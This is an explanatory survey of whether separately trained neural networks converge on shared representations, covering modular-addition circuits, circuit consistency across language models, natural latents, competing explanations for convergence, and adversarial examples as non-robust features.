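The best wrong answers now trail the correct one by 1 instead of 0.13. Trained networks likewise use several circles, each with its own frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' account, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises, a network first memorises the examples, then forms the circuit, and finally removes what it had memorised.

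For a while this looked like the way networks add. But Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that solve the same task differently. They named the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network does not multiply cosines and sines. It averages the two points, which for 8 and 6 gives

((−0.5, −0.87) + (−1, 0)) / 2 = (−0.75, −0.43)

This midpoint lies at 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Doubling works because the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on a single line through the centre, from 30° to 210°, like a cut across a pizza. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, which it can do using absolute values, and these are easy for ordinary neurons to compute.

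The two methods make different mistakes. The sums 1 + 1, 8 + 6, 5 + 9 and 4 + 10 all equal 2 on the clock face, but their midpoints lie at distances of 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 from the centre. A midpoint at the centre is on every line, so a Pizza network can't determine 4 + 10 from that circle, while a Clock network handles all four sums equally well. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, which would make sense if each copy handles sums that others can't.

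Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza method depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, and the switch between the two was abrupt. Some networks used still more complicated methods. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles but use those features differently, so a study that compared only their features would find close agreement and miss the difference.

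### One family of solutions

Modular addition belongs to a larger class of problems. A group, in mathematics, is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks of different designs to predict the result of doing one action after another. They proposed that the networks turn each action a into a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions:

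ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

A network can then score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹, which is highest when c is the right answer. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(A + B − C), so the Clock's score is a special case.

Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, just as a clock face allows circles with different frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks used solutions from this one family, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily between training runs. The researchers could use the mathematics to identify the solutions a new network might learn, but not to predict which of them it would learn. This fits weak universality better than strong universality.

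Even the family is open to dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that combine rearrangements of five or six items and explained them instead in terms of cosets, which are regularly structured subsets of a group. On the clock face, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 form a coset because they leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses cosets to unify the Clock and Pizza algorithms. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 11 can be identified by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a clock face, we can add their remainders. 8 has remainders 2 and 0, and 6 has remainders 0 and 2, so the sums are 2 and 2. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is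 2.

These networks add modulo 59, and because 59 is prime, exact cosets of this kind do not exist. The paper argues that the networks use approximate ones. In one group of neurons, activity completes 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, so it repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 steps. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, so its activity depends roughly on the remainder after division by 4. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and combining the groups leaves only one. The paper finds this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and in a Clock network. It also reports that Pizza neurons look nearly the same as simple periodic ones after the inputs are relabelled.

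Two networks can share an algorithm under one description and not under another. Both the Clock and the Pizza combine approximate remainders, but they use different operations, and separate training runs can produce networks that use different frequencies. The most abstract description fits the most networks but predicts the least about each one. A researcher who had only that description would know to look for periodic neurons in a new network, but couldn't predict that the network would struggle with 4 + 10. A safety researcher would often care more about such failures than about the general method.

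### The same task in different language models

Nobody can work out everything a language model does in this way, so researchers usually trace the circuit behind one narrow task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked several such circuits as models of different sizes trained. The models acquired each ability, and the components behind it, after similar amounts of text. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, and it often reappeared at other sizes. This is encouraging for learning about large models from small ones, but the comparison across sizes used the Pythia family, whose members share a design and training text.

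*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) compared models from three families: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The main task was indirect object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary".

To trace a circuit, the team asked what makes each attention head attend where it does. Before a final normalisation, the strength with which a head at position d attends to position s is

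score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

where the x's are the vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix belonging to the head. The right-hand side breaks Ω into pairs of directions u and v with strengths σ. Each vector x is also a sum of what earlier components wrote into it. The team could therefore list every earlier component's contribution along every direction, and remove the most influential ones until the head stopped attending to that position. They called the removed contributions signals, and repeated the procedure backwards from the answer to get a circuit for a single prompt.

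The circuits were similar in size, averaging 85 components in GPT-2 Small, 76 in Pythia and 87 in Gemma, although Gemma is more than ten times larger than the other two models. But GPT-2's circuits changed mainly with the order of the names in the sentence, while Pythia's changed mainly with smaller differences in wording. The two models also had different kinds of signals. An explanation of how GPT-2 finds "Mary" would therefore be a poor guide to how Pythia does it, even though people would say both models are doing the same task.

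The signals are partly readable. One language model wrote descriptions of them and another checked the descriptions. In GPT-2, 63% of signals passed a statistical test for having a consistent meaning, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test only measures whether a description does better on text that activates the signal than on random text, and comparing three models from different families cannot show whether readability changes with model size.

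Franco and colleagues also gave the models the task in several languages. The models reused many of the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language, so a diagram of the components alone would have missed the difference. Related languages had more similar circuits.

### Different circuits within one model

If a model handles two versions of a task differently, then two models might seem to disagree merely because researchers tested them on different versions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much circuits vary inside GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it works when the rest of the model receives misleading input:

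faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

A circuit can have high faithfulness and still combine separate mechanisms. The team ran an automated search on a dataset in which half the prompts were additions and half were questions about which object was in which box. In Llama, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found from additions alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the model handles the two tasks in different ways, and the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

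They then wrote variants of individual tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit for one worked on the other.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
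| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Most pairs in the total come from the box task, so the overall figure of 43 in 136 would change with a different mix of tasks, and the contrast between tasks is more informative. Circuits for repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform, transferred every time in all three models, although the team wrote only three variants of that task. Universality may be easiest to find for induction partly because induction is unusually uniform.

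### Components, neurons and features

The answer also depends on which parts of a model researchers use to describe a circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They described each circuit once as a set of single neurons and once as a set of whole components, namely attention heads and MLP blocks (the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer).

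They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the task as a whole. Suppose the circuits for three prompts consist of parts {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Parts 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least half of these circuits, so they make up the task's circuit. They cover three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67%.

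For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also described circuits in terms of sparse-autoencoder features. They measured how much accuracy each task lost when they removed its own circuit and when they removed another task's. The last column below shows the first loss minus the second, as a share of the task's normal accuracy.

| Parts | Reuse in Gemma-2-2B | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
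| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | about 0% |
| Features | 17% on average | 28% |
| Neurons | 9% on average | 30% |

The high figure for components is weak evidence about how the model does any one task, because the components that recur across prompts are ones that nearly everything uses. Gemma has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit consisted of the top 24 components. For every task, MLP blocks took up at least 20 of those 24 places on average. Any two circuits were therefore bound to overlap heavily, and removing either one deleted most of the model's MLP blocks, which harmed every task that depends on them.

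The low reuse figures for features and neurons may understate the model's consistency. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, while removing the most important features for each prompt made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. This would be expected if the model followed the same steps each time with different names. But reuse would also be low if the steps changed, so we can't distinguish the two from reuse alone. Addition was an exception, with reuse of 41% for features and only 4% for neurons, so studying features can sometimes uncover regularity that isn't visible in single neurons.

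The tracing method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same models and tasks, and the components the two methods found for a given task overlapped by only 23%. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

These results concern consistency within one model, but they affect what researchers can claim about sharing between models. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap alone cannot support that conclusion. Nor can two models' circuits having similar kinds of components show, on its own, that the models share an algorithm. If two models' circuits for a task seem to have few features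 in common, that is weak evidence of different algorithms when one model's circuits for two prompts differ almost as much. As with dictionaries of features, researchers need to use the variation within each model as the baseline, and to trace both models with the same method and prompts.

A description of what a part does is easier to apply to a new model than a list of parts. Researchers can test a new model for induction heads with a few repeated random tokens, then disable the heads to see which abilities get worse. They can't yet do the same for most behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as deception, because nobody has described the circuits behind it precisely enough to look for them.

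## Why networks converge: the world, the training pressures or the human data

Separately trained networks share some of their geometry, many of their more important features and at least a few circuits. Whether stronger networks will share them too depends on the cause. Networks may be alike because they model the same world, because they learn under similar pressures, or because people produced their training data. More than one of these can be true. For example, the world might explain why networks detect edges, while human writing explains why they have a feature for legal citations.

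### The structure of the world

Huh and colleagues start from the way researchers normally train a network. In simplified form, training looks for

the f in F that minimises (average of L(f, x) over the training data) + R(f)

where F is the set of functions the network could compute, L measures its errors, and R is an optional penalty for complexity. Their three reasons for convergence each concern one part of this formula.

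The errors L matter because each new task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell lemons from limes can succeed by representing only colour. If it must also tell lemons from yellow tennis balls, it needs shape or texture. Predicting the next word already amounts to many such tasks, because texts cover so many subjects.

The set F grows with the network, and so does the chance that it contains the best representation. But a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect a bias towards simplicity to keep it from doing so. The penalty R can favour simple solutions, and networks tend to find them even without one.

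All this could happen without the networks modelling reality, since they could converge equally well on the best representation of a misleading dataset. Huh and colleagues therefore add that a network with enough data should get better at predicting the world, not just its training examples. They also work out what networks would converge on in an idealised world.

This world is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image and a writer turns it into a description, without losing any information. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from events close together and some picked at random, and learns to tell which are which. The best solution gives each observation a vector f such that

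f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby observations are a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive if a and b appear together more often than by chance, and negative if less often.

Suppose cups are 10% of all observations and saucers are 5%. If they were unrelated, 0.5% of nearby pairs would be a cup and then a saucer. Suppose the actual share is 2%, which is four times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. Bicycles are also 10% of observations, but a cup and then a bicycle make up only 0.25% of pairs instead of 1%, so their PMI is −2. The images and the descriptions record the same events, so a network trained only on images and a network trained only on descriptions would arrive at the same numbers, and their CKA would be 1.

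Real descriptions leave things out. For example, writers may rarely mention the saucer under a cup because readers take it for granted. If cup and saucer made up only 0.5% of nearby pairs in text, and the overall frequencies stayed the same, the pair's PMI would be 0 in text and still 2 in images. The language model would have learned what writers tend to mention instead of how often cups and saucers appear together. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information. *Reality and Practice* (2026) objects more generally that the proof's end point is a statistic of whatever process generates the data, and that the mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind it.

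### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops the idea that the world favours certain concepts. It starts from translation between agents, rather than training, and examines when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

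Suppose a traveller sends two postcards, X₁ and X₂, from the same city. Each card gives the city's name and shows one of its sights, which the traveller picked at random. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither card tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either card alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

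| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The continent | No, because two cards from Europe will also name the same city | Yes |
| The city | Yes | Yes |
| The city and the sight on the first card | Yes | No, because the second card does not show that sight |

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines every latent that meets the redundancy condition. This is because a mediating latent accounts for everything the cards have in common, and a redundant latent is one of those things. Suppose Alice explains the cards by the city, and Bob uses another latent that fully explains the connection between the cards. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the city, even if that latent also contains other information.

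They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first card as his latent, since it accounts for everything the two cards share. If Alice's concept depended on something the first card does not show, Bob's latent would not determine it. The same applies if Bob uses the second card. So Alice can be certain of a translation only if her concept can be read off either card alone, which is the redundancy condition.

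The results also hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and on average the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The flips are independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

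Their standard physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Any large part of the gas gives almost the same estimate of its temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated parts are nearly independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and a physicist from any culture who could predict the gas's behavior as well as we can would have the information needed to compute its temperature.

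However, the guarantee holds only if the two agents make the same predictions about the observations in question and agree on how to divide those observations into parts, and if the other agent's latents explain the whole connection between those parts. A much stronger model might meet these conditions for everyday objects but not in areas where it predicts better than people do.

A natural latent also does not always exist. If the traveller sometimes moves to another city between cards, the first card still helps you guess the second, but no latent, including the city of departure, meets both conditions exactly. Many concepts that matter to people could be like this, with pieces of evidence that usually agree but sometimes conflict.

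Even when a natural latent exists, another agent may not use it as a separate concept. If Bob stores the entire first card, his model determines the city but has no variable for it, and someone would still have to find the function that extracts the city. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many systems will represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the observations, and systems with limited bandwidth benefit from small variables. This is a plausible reason to expect convergence, but it is not part of the theorem.

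### Shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, puts more weight on the learner. It compares networks to animals that evolved similar bodies separately. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike because they all had to move through water quickly and efficiently. But their shape also depended on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. The essay predicts that learners with similar data, aims and constraints will likewise arrive at similar abstractions, but that a change in architecture or training may break the similarity.

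Some of the constraints apply to every learner. Computation uses energy, so compression helps, for instance by treating an apple as one object instead of tracking its atoms. The author therefore expects even aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and a concept of solid objects. They would share our concepts of money and promises mainly if they studied people or learned from human data.

The essay's main evidence that convergence can be fragile comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier and a person usually agree about ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers when they saw an image at several resolutions at once. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for instance, required adding a dark outline and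 letting the white parts pass for snow. The essay's author concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on this consistency requirement as well as on the photographs. One could also conclude that the standard classifiers had learned the concepts badly, and that better learners would find the human-like version without the requirement.

In reply, a commenter questions how different the two hypotheses are, since the natural abstraction hypothesis already assumes pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, which the commenter considers nearly universal. The distinction between natural and convergent abstractions makes little practical difference if these pressures are enough for convergence, but the natural abstraction hypothesis loses most of its appeal if learners must share others. The disagreement is therefore about how much two learners must have in common to converge.

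An earlier essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that systems need a great deal in common to learn the same concepts. Its main example is a game in which a program can turn each pixel on a 6 by 6 grid black or white. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but if training penalises long programs, it should learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second program, which scores points for a white rim and a black centre, should instead learn "rim" and "centre". The two programs would learn different concepts even though they have the same world, senses and constraints.

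The essay concludes that two systems converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. It warns that so many conditions bring the natural abstraction hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

A reply to this essay says that the hypothesis was always about systems with broad abilities. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A narrow system uses some of them, depending partly on its goals and senses, while a system that can do almost anything needs nearly all of them. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but found the concepts useful once their abilities had grown. The reply grants that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general systems failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

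This answers the pixel example, since a program that plays one tiny game is very narrow. It also implies that successors should share more concepts with people as they become more general. But the idea is difficult to test on today's most general models, because their designers have given them such similar goals and constraints. One reason for this, which Huh and colleagues mention, is that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips, so the hardware can push researchers towards similar networks.

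### Human data

People choose what to photograph and what to write about. A vision model and a language model can converge because both learn what people notice. For example, people often photograph and write about cars, and in both cases they treat a car as one thing.

More varied data reduces this influence but may not remove it. People designed satellites to record certain kinds of light, at resolutions they found useful, over places that interested them. Medical scans reflect what doctors want to diagnose, and most microphones cover the range of human hearing. Combining all these datasets would still show the world as people measured and described it. Networks trained on them might agree with each other but not with a learner that gathered its own data differently.

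According to the human-data explanation, people influence what networks learn by selecting what to record and by describing it. Selection limits a network to part of the world, but the network can still learn the real structure of that part, just as astronomers can make real discoveries wherever they choose to point a telescope. Description has more influence, because a network trained on captions or labels also learns which things people count as the same. The explanation is therefore more convincing for networks that learn from text or labels than for those that learn from measurements.

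*Reality and Practice* gives a philosophical version of the explanation, based on Wittgenstein's later work. On this reading, categories are useful compressions without sharp definitions, and images and words correspond because people use them together, within limits set by physics. The shared geometry would then reflect human practice at a particular time, and it should change when practice does. Huh and colleagues themselves expect the biases of larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately. If so, networks will converge partly on patterns in the data that misrepresent the world.

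### Why more convergence settles so little

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar representations are not enough to show that networks are converging on reality. The same evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Suppose you think that one of the three explanations is the main cause of convergence, and you give each a probability of one third. You then learn that two new language models, both trained on web text, have similar representations. The world explanation made this 95% likely, and the other two made it 90% likely. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the world explanation is

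(⅓ × 0.95) / (⅓ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.90) = 0.345

So your confidence rises from 33.3% to 34.5%. Ten such findings would raise it to 46% if they were independent. But findings from models that learn from the same websites are not independent, so each further comparison adds less evidence than the one before.

Other observations would be more useful. Each row of this table starts again from one third for each explanation.

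| Observation | Likelihood if world | Likelihood if pressures | Likelihood if human data | New probabilities, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models trained on web text are alike | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 34.5%, 32.7%, 32.7% |
| A model trained on web photographs and one trained on a robot's own recordings are alike | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50%, 36%, 14% |
| Two language models make the same mistakes, which are also common in human writing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 15%, 23%, 62% |

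Shared mistakes help identify the cause of convergence because two models can agree on a correct answer whatever the cause, but they do not learn a false one from the world. If a multiple-choice question has three wrong options, two models that both get it wrong by guessing will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. If language models pick the same one much more often than that, something other than the truth is making them alike.

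Correlated errors would still not prove that the data are responsible. One wrong option may look more plausible than the others, or two models may share a design flaw. To find out, a researcher could compare models that share a design but were trained on different data with models that share training data but differ in design. The researcher could also check whether the shared errors appear in the training text.

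### What should happen when the conditions change

The likelihoods differ most when somebody changes the conditions of training. In their simple forms, the explanations make these predictions.

| Main cause | Different data | Different objective | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Networks stay alike if the data carry the same information about the same things | They stay alike if the objective needs broad knowledge | They stay alike if both designs are powerful enough |
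| Pressures | They stay alike if the other conditions are similar | They grow apart | They may grow apart |
| Human data | They grow apart where people no longer select or describe the data | They stay mostly alike | They stay mostly alike |

The conditions in the table make the explanations hard to refute. If two networks fail to converge, a supporter of the world explanation can say that the networks' data lacked some information or that their tasks were too narrow. An experiment is most informative when the researchers can rule out such excuses beforehand.

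### Changing the objective

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on every collection, and then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also most alike on another:

consistency = correlation between all pairs' CKA scores on collection A and their scores on collection B

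The average over all pairs of collections was 0.76. Training objective affected the consistency of the similarities more than architecture or size did. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities, and models trained to classify images had the least consistent. Models that had learned to match images with text were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

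Consistency is different from similarity, since models can be consistently unlike each other. But both findings suggest that the objective matters, as the pressures explanation predicts. However, these models were not trained for the comparison, and those with different objectives also had different training data. Only image–text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. Captions are human data as well as part of the objective, so the close agreement among image–text models fits the human-data explanation equally well. Among large, diverse datasets, size seemed to matter little, but training on less diverse images noticeably changed the results.

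Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models that perform equally well have similar representations. On datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers, they usually did. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds, many pairs of models performed well with quite different representations. The team suggests that varied photographs contain many clues, such as the background, so more than one strategy can succeed. This result is evidence against the idea that general competence allows only one representation. That evidence may be weaker for much more capable models, if tasks that the alternative strategies can't solve eventually force those models to change strategy.

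### Changing the images

Researchers can separate the effects of objectives and data by training the networks themselves. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, using DINOv3, a family of self-supervised vision transformers. They trained four sizes, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on the same 1.7 billion images. They then trained three identical networks of 300 million parameters on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs (including Instagram posts and street views), one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells.

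They compared the networks with human brains instead of with one another. For each network, they fitted a linear map from its activations to brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They scored each network by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to photographs left out of the fit.

Network size, amount of training and type of training image all affected the brain-similarity score. For a version with 7 billion parameters, the average score across the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and it reached half its final value about 2% of the way through training. Size had a smaller effect. The smallest of the four networks scored 0.096, and the largest, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 0.107. The most brain-like networks were the largest ones with the most training on ordinary photographs.

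The comparison of image types is unusually well controlled because the three networks differed in nothing else. It shows that architecture and objective alone do not determine how brain-like a network becomes. But it does not show whether the similarity comes from the world itself or from the way people record it. Satellite and microscope images show different things from ordinary photographs, so both explanations predict a difference. The people in the scanners were also looking at everyday scenes, which gives a network trained on such scenes an advantage. A more decisive experiment would use the same scenes without a person choosing the shots, perhaps with cameras that take pictures in random directions at random times.

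Different parts of a representation may also have different causes. Raugel and colleagues found that the networks first came to resemble the brain's early visual areas during training, and needed far more data to resemble areas towards the front. Making the networks larger also mainly increased their resemblance to the areas towards the front. Edges and textures look much the same in almost any set of photographs, so a network can learn them quickly from many sources. The representations learned later had more opportunity to depend on what the photographs showed.

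### Learning from measurements and simulations

The materials models from Imperial College London are a better test of the influence of human descriptions because they agree without having learned from captions. In the invented table, they would come closest to the observation about the robot's recordings. But they also had similar targets, so they do little to show whether the world or shared training pressures produced the agreement. They also concern atoms, where physics largely determines which structures matter, so we can't infer from them that networks would converge on concepts such as fairness or intention without human text.

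*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which are networks that take recent observations and an action and predict the next observation. The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Each model had a fixed image encoder, which turned pictures into vectors, and a predictor, which learned to forecast those vectors. The encoders had been trained in different ways, but the predictors were all transformers with the same basic design and the same kind of objective.

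The team used the predictor with the best overall results, which had a small DINOv2 encoder, as a fixed reference and measured the other predictors' similarity to it with mutual kNN. During training, predictors with two quite different encoders, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference in most tasks. The predictor with a convolutional ResNet encoder stayed dissimilar to it.

The predictors seem to have become more alike by learning to predict the same environment, not just by inheriting similarity from their encoders, which were already somewhat alike. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the encoders, between the predictors after one round of training, and between the predictors after ten rounds. Agreement was usually lower between the early predictors than between the encoders, then often rose with training. In several tasks the predictors became less like their own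 encoders over the same period, so they were not just returning to the encoders' similarity.

The predictors were also partly interchangeable. When the team stitched the first three layers of one to the last three of another, the combined models succeeded in 72% to 90% of maze trials. In a harder task, getting past a wall, combinations of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded in 62% and 64% of trials. But when the early layers came from the MAE predictor, success dropped to 2% or less. The team attributes this to the MAE model's weaker planning in that task, since stitching cannot supply information that the early layers lack.

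Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet gap to architecture, which would support the pressures explanation. But their experiment does not isolate architecture, because a ResNet encoder can also differ from the others in size, original training and feature quality. The ResNet model planned badly in most tasks. In the maze, however, it succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more often than the models with larger DINOv2 encoders, even though its representation was still the least similar to the reference. So different representations worked about equally well in at least one simple task.

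When training continued for up to 50 rounds, similarity rose in some cases and levelled off or fell in others, although the ResNet model generally remained the outlier.

These simulations have no captions, and the predictors learn from the consequences of actions, somewhat like a successor that learns from its own experience. But the encoders were trained on images that people collected, and they stayed fixed throughout. If the predictors share a concept of an object, for example, it may come from those images. Training the encoders from scratch inside the simulation would remove that influence, and using different objectives there would show whether a shared environment is enough by itself to produce convergence.

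## Why agreement between networks need not mean that people can read them

The hopeful argument holds only if people can also read what the networks share. None of the three explanations for convergence guarantees this. A pattern can be real, useful for the task and easy for networks to learn, and still mean nothing to a person. Image classifiers are the clearest example.

### Shared patterns that people cannot see

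An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The changes to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. Changes designed for one network often cause errors in others, even when the other networks have a different architecture and were trained on different samples of the data.

A made-up example shows how patterns too faint for people to see can still help a network classify images. Suppose that 1,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. A network that adds up the differences from average gets about 10 for a cat and −10 for a dog, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the sign of the total is right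 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker darkens each of these pixels by 0.02 in cat photographs, the average total drops to −10, and the network is wrong about them 99.9% of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define such features precisely. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let δ be any change small enough to be allowed. A feature f is

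useful if the average of y · f(x) is above 0
robust if the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) is also above 0

The total in the example is useful but not robust, since the two averages are 10 and −10.

To test whether real networks rely on such features, the team built a training set from altered photographs. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They made tiny changes to the photograph until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on normal photographs with the right labels.

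In a second version, they gave every image in a class the label of the same other class, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". The table shows accuracy on normal photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

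CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because a network that fitted that training set by learning what dogs visibly look like and calling them cats would have got normal photographs of dogs wrong. The network must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though it could have learned the visible ones instead.

Different networks also share these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but one would expect this result if the networks had similar invisible features.

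Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not use them. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. The test photographs also came from the same collections as the training photographs, so some of the faint patterns may be quirks of how people took or processed the pictures. Even so, shared features need not be readable, because the networks still agree on something useful that people cannot name.

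### Training at several resolutions

The multi-resolution classifiers mentioned earlier seemed to close this gap. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), inspired by the small, constant movements of the eye, gave a network four versions of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They also combined predictions from several layers, because changes that fool the last layer usually leave the middle layers' predictions intact.

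Changing a cloud into a mountain was one of several alterations that fooled this network and made sense to people. Adding one well-placed edge turned a pear into two apples, and making an elephant green and spiky turned it into a dinosaur. Starting from a plain grey square and aiming for "apple" produced a picture that people would recognise as an apple.

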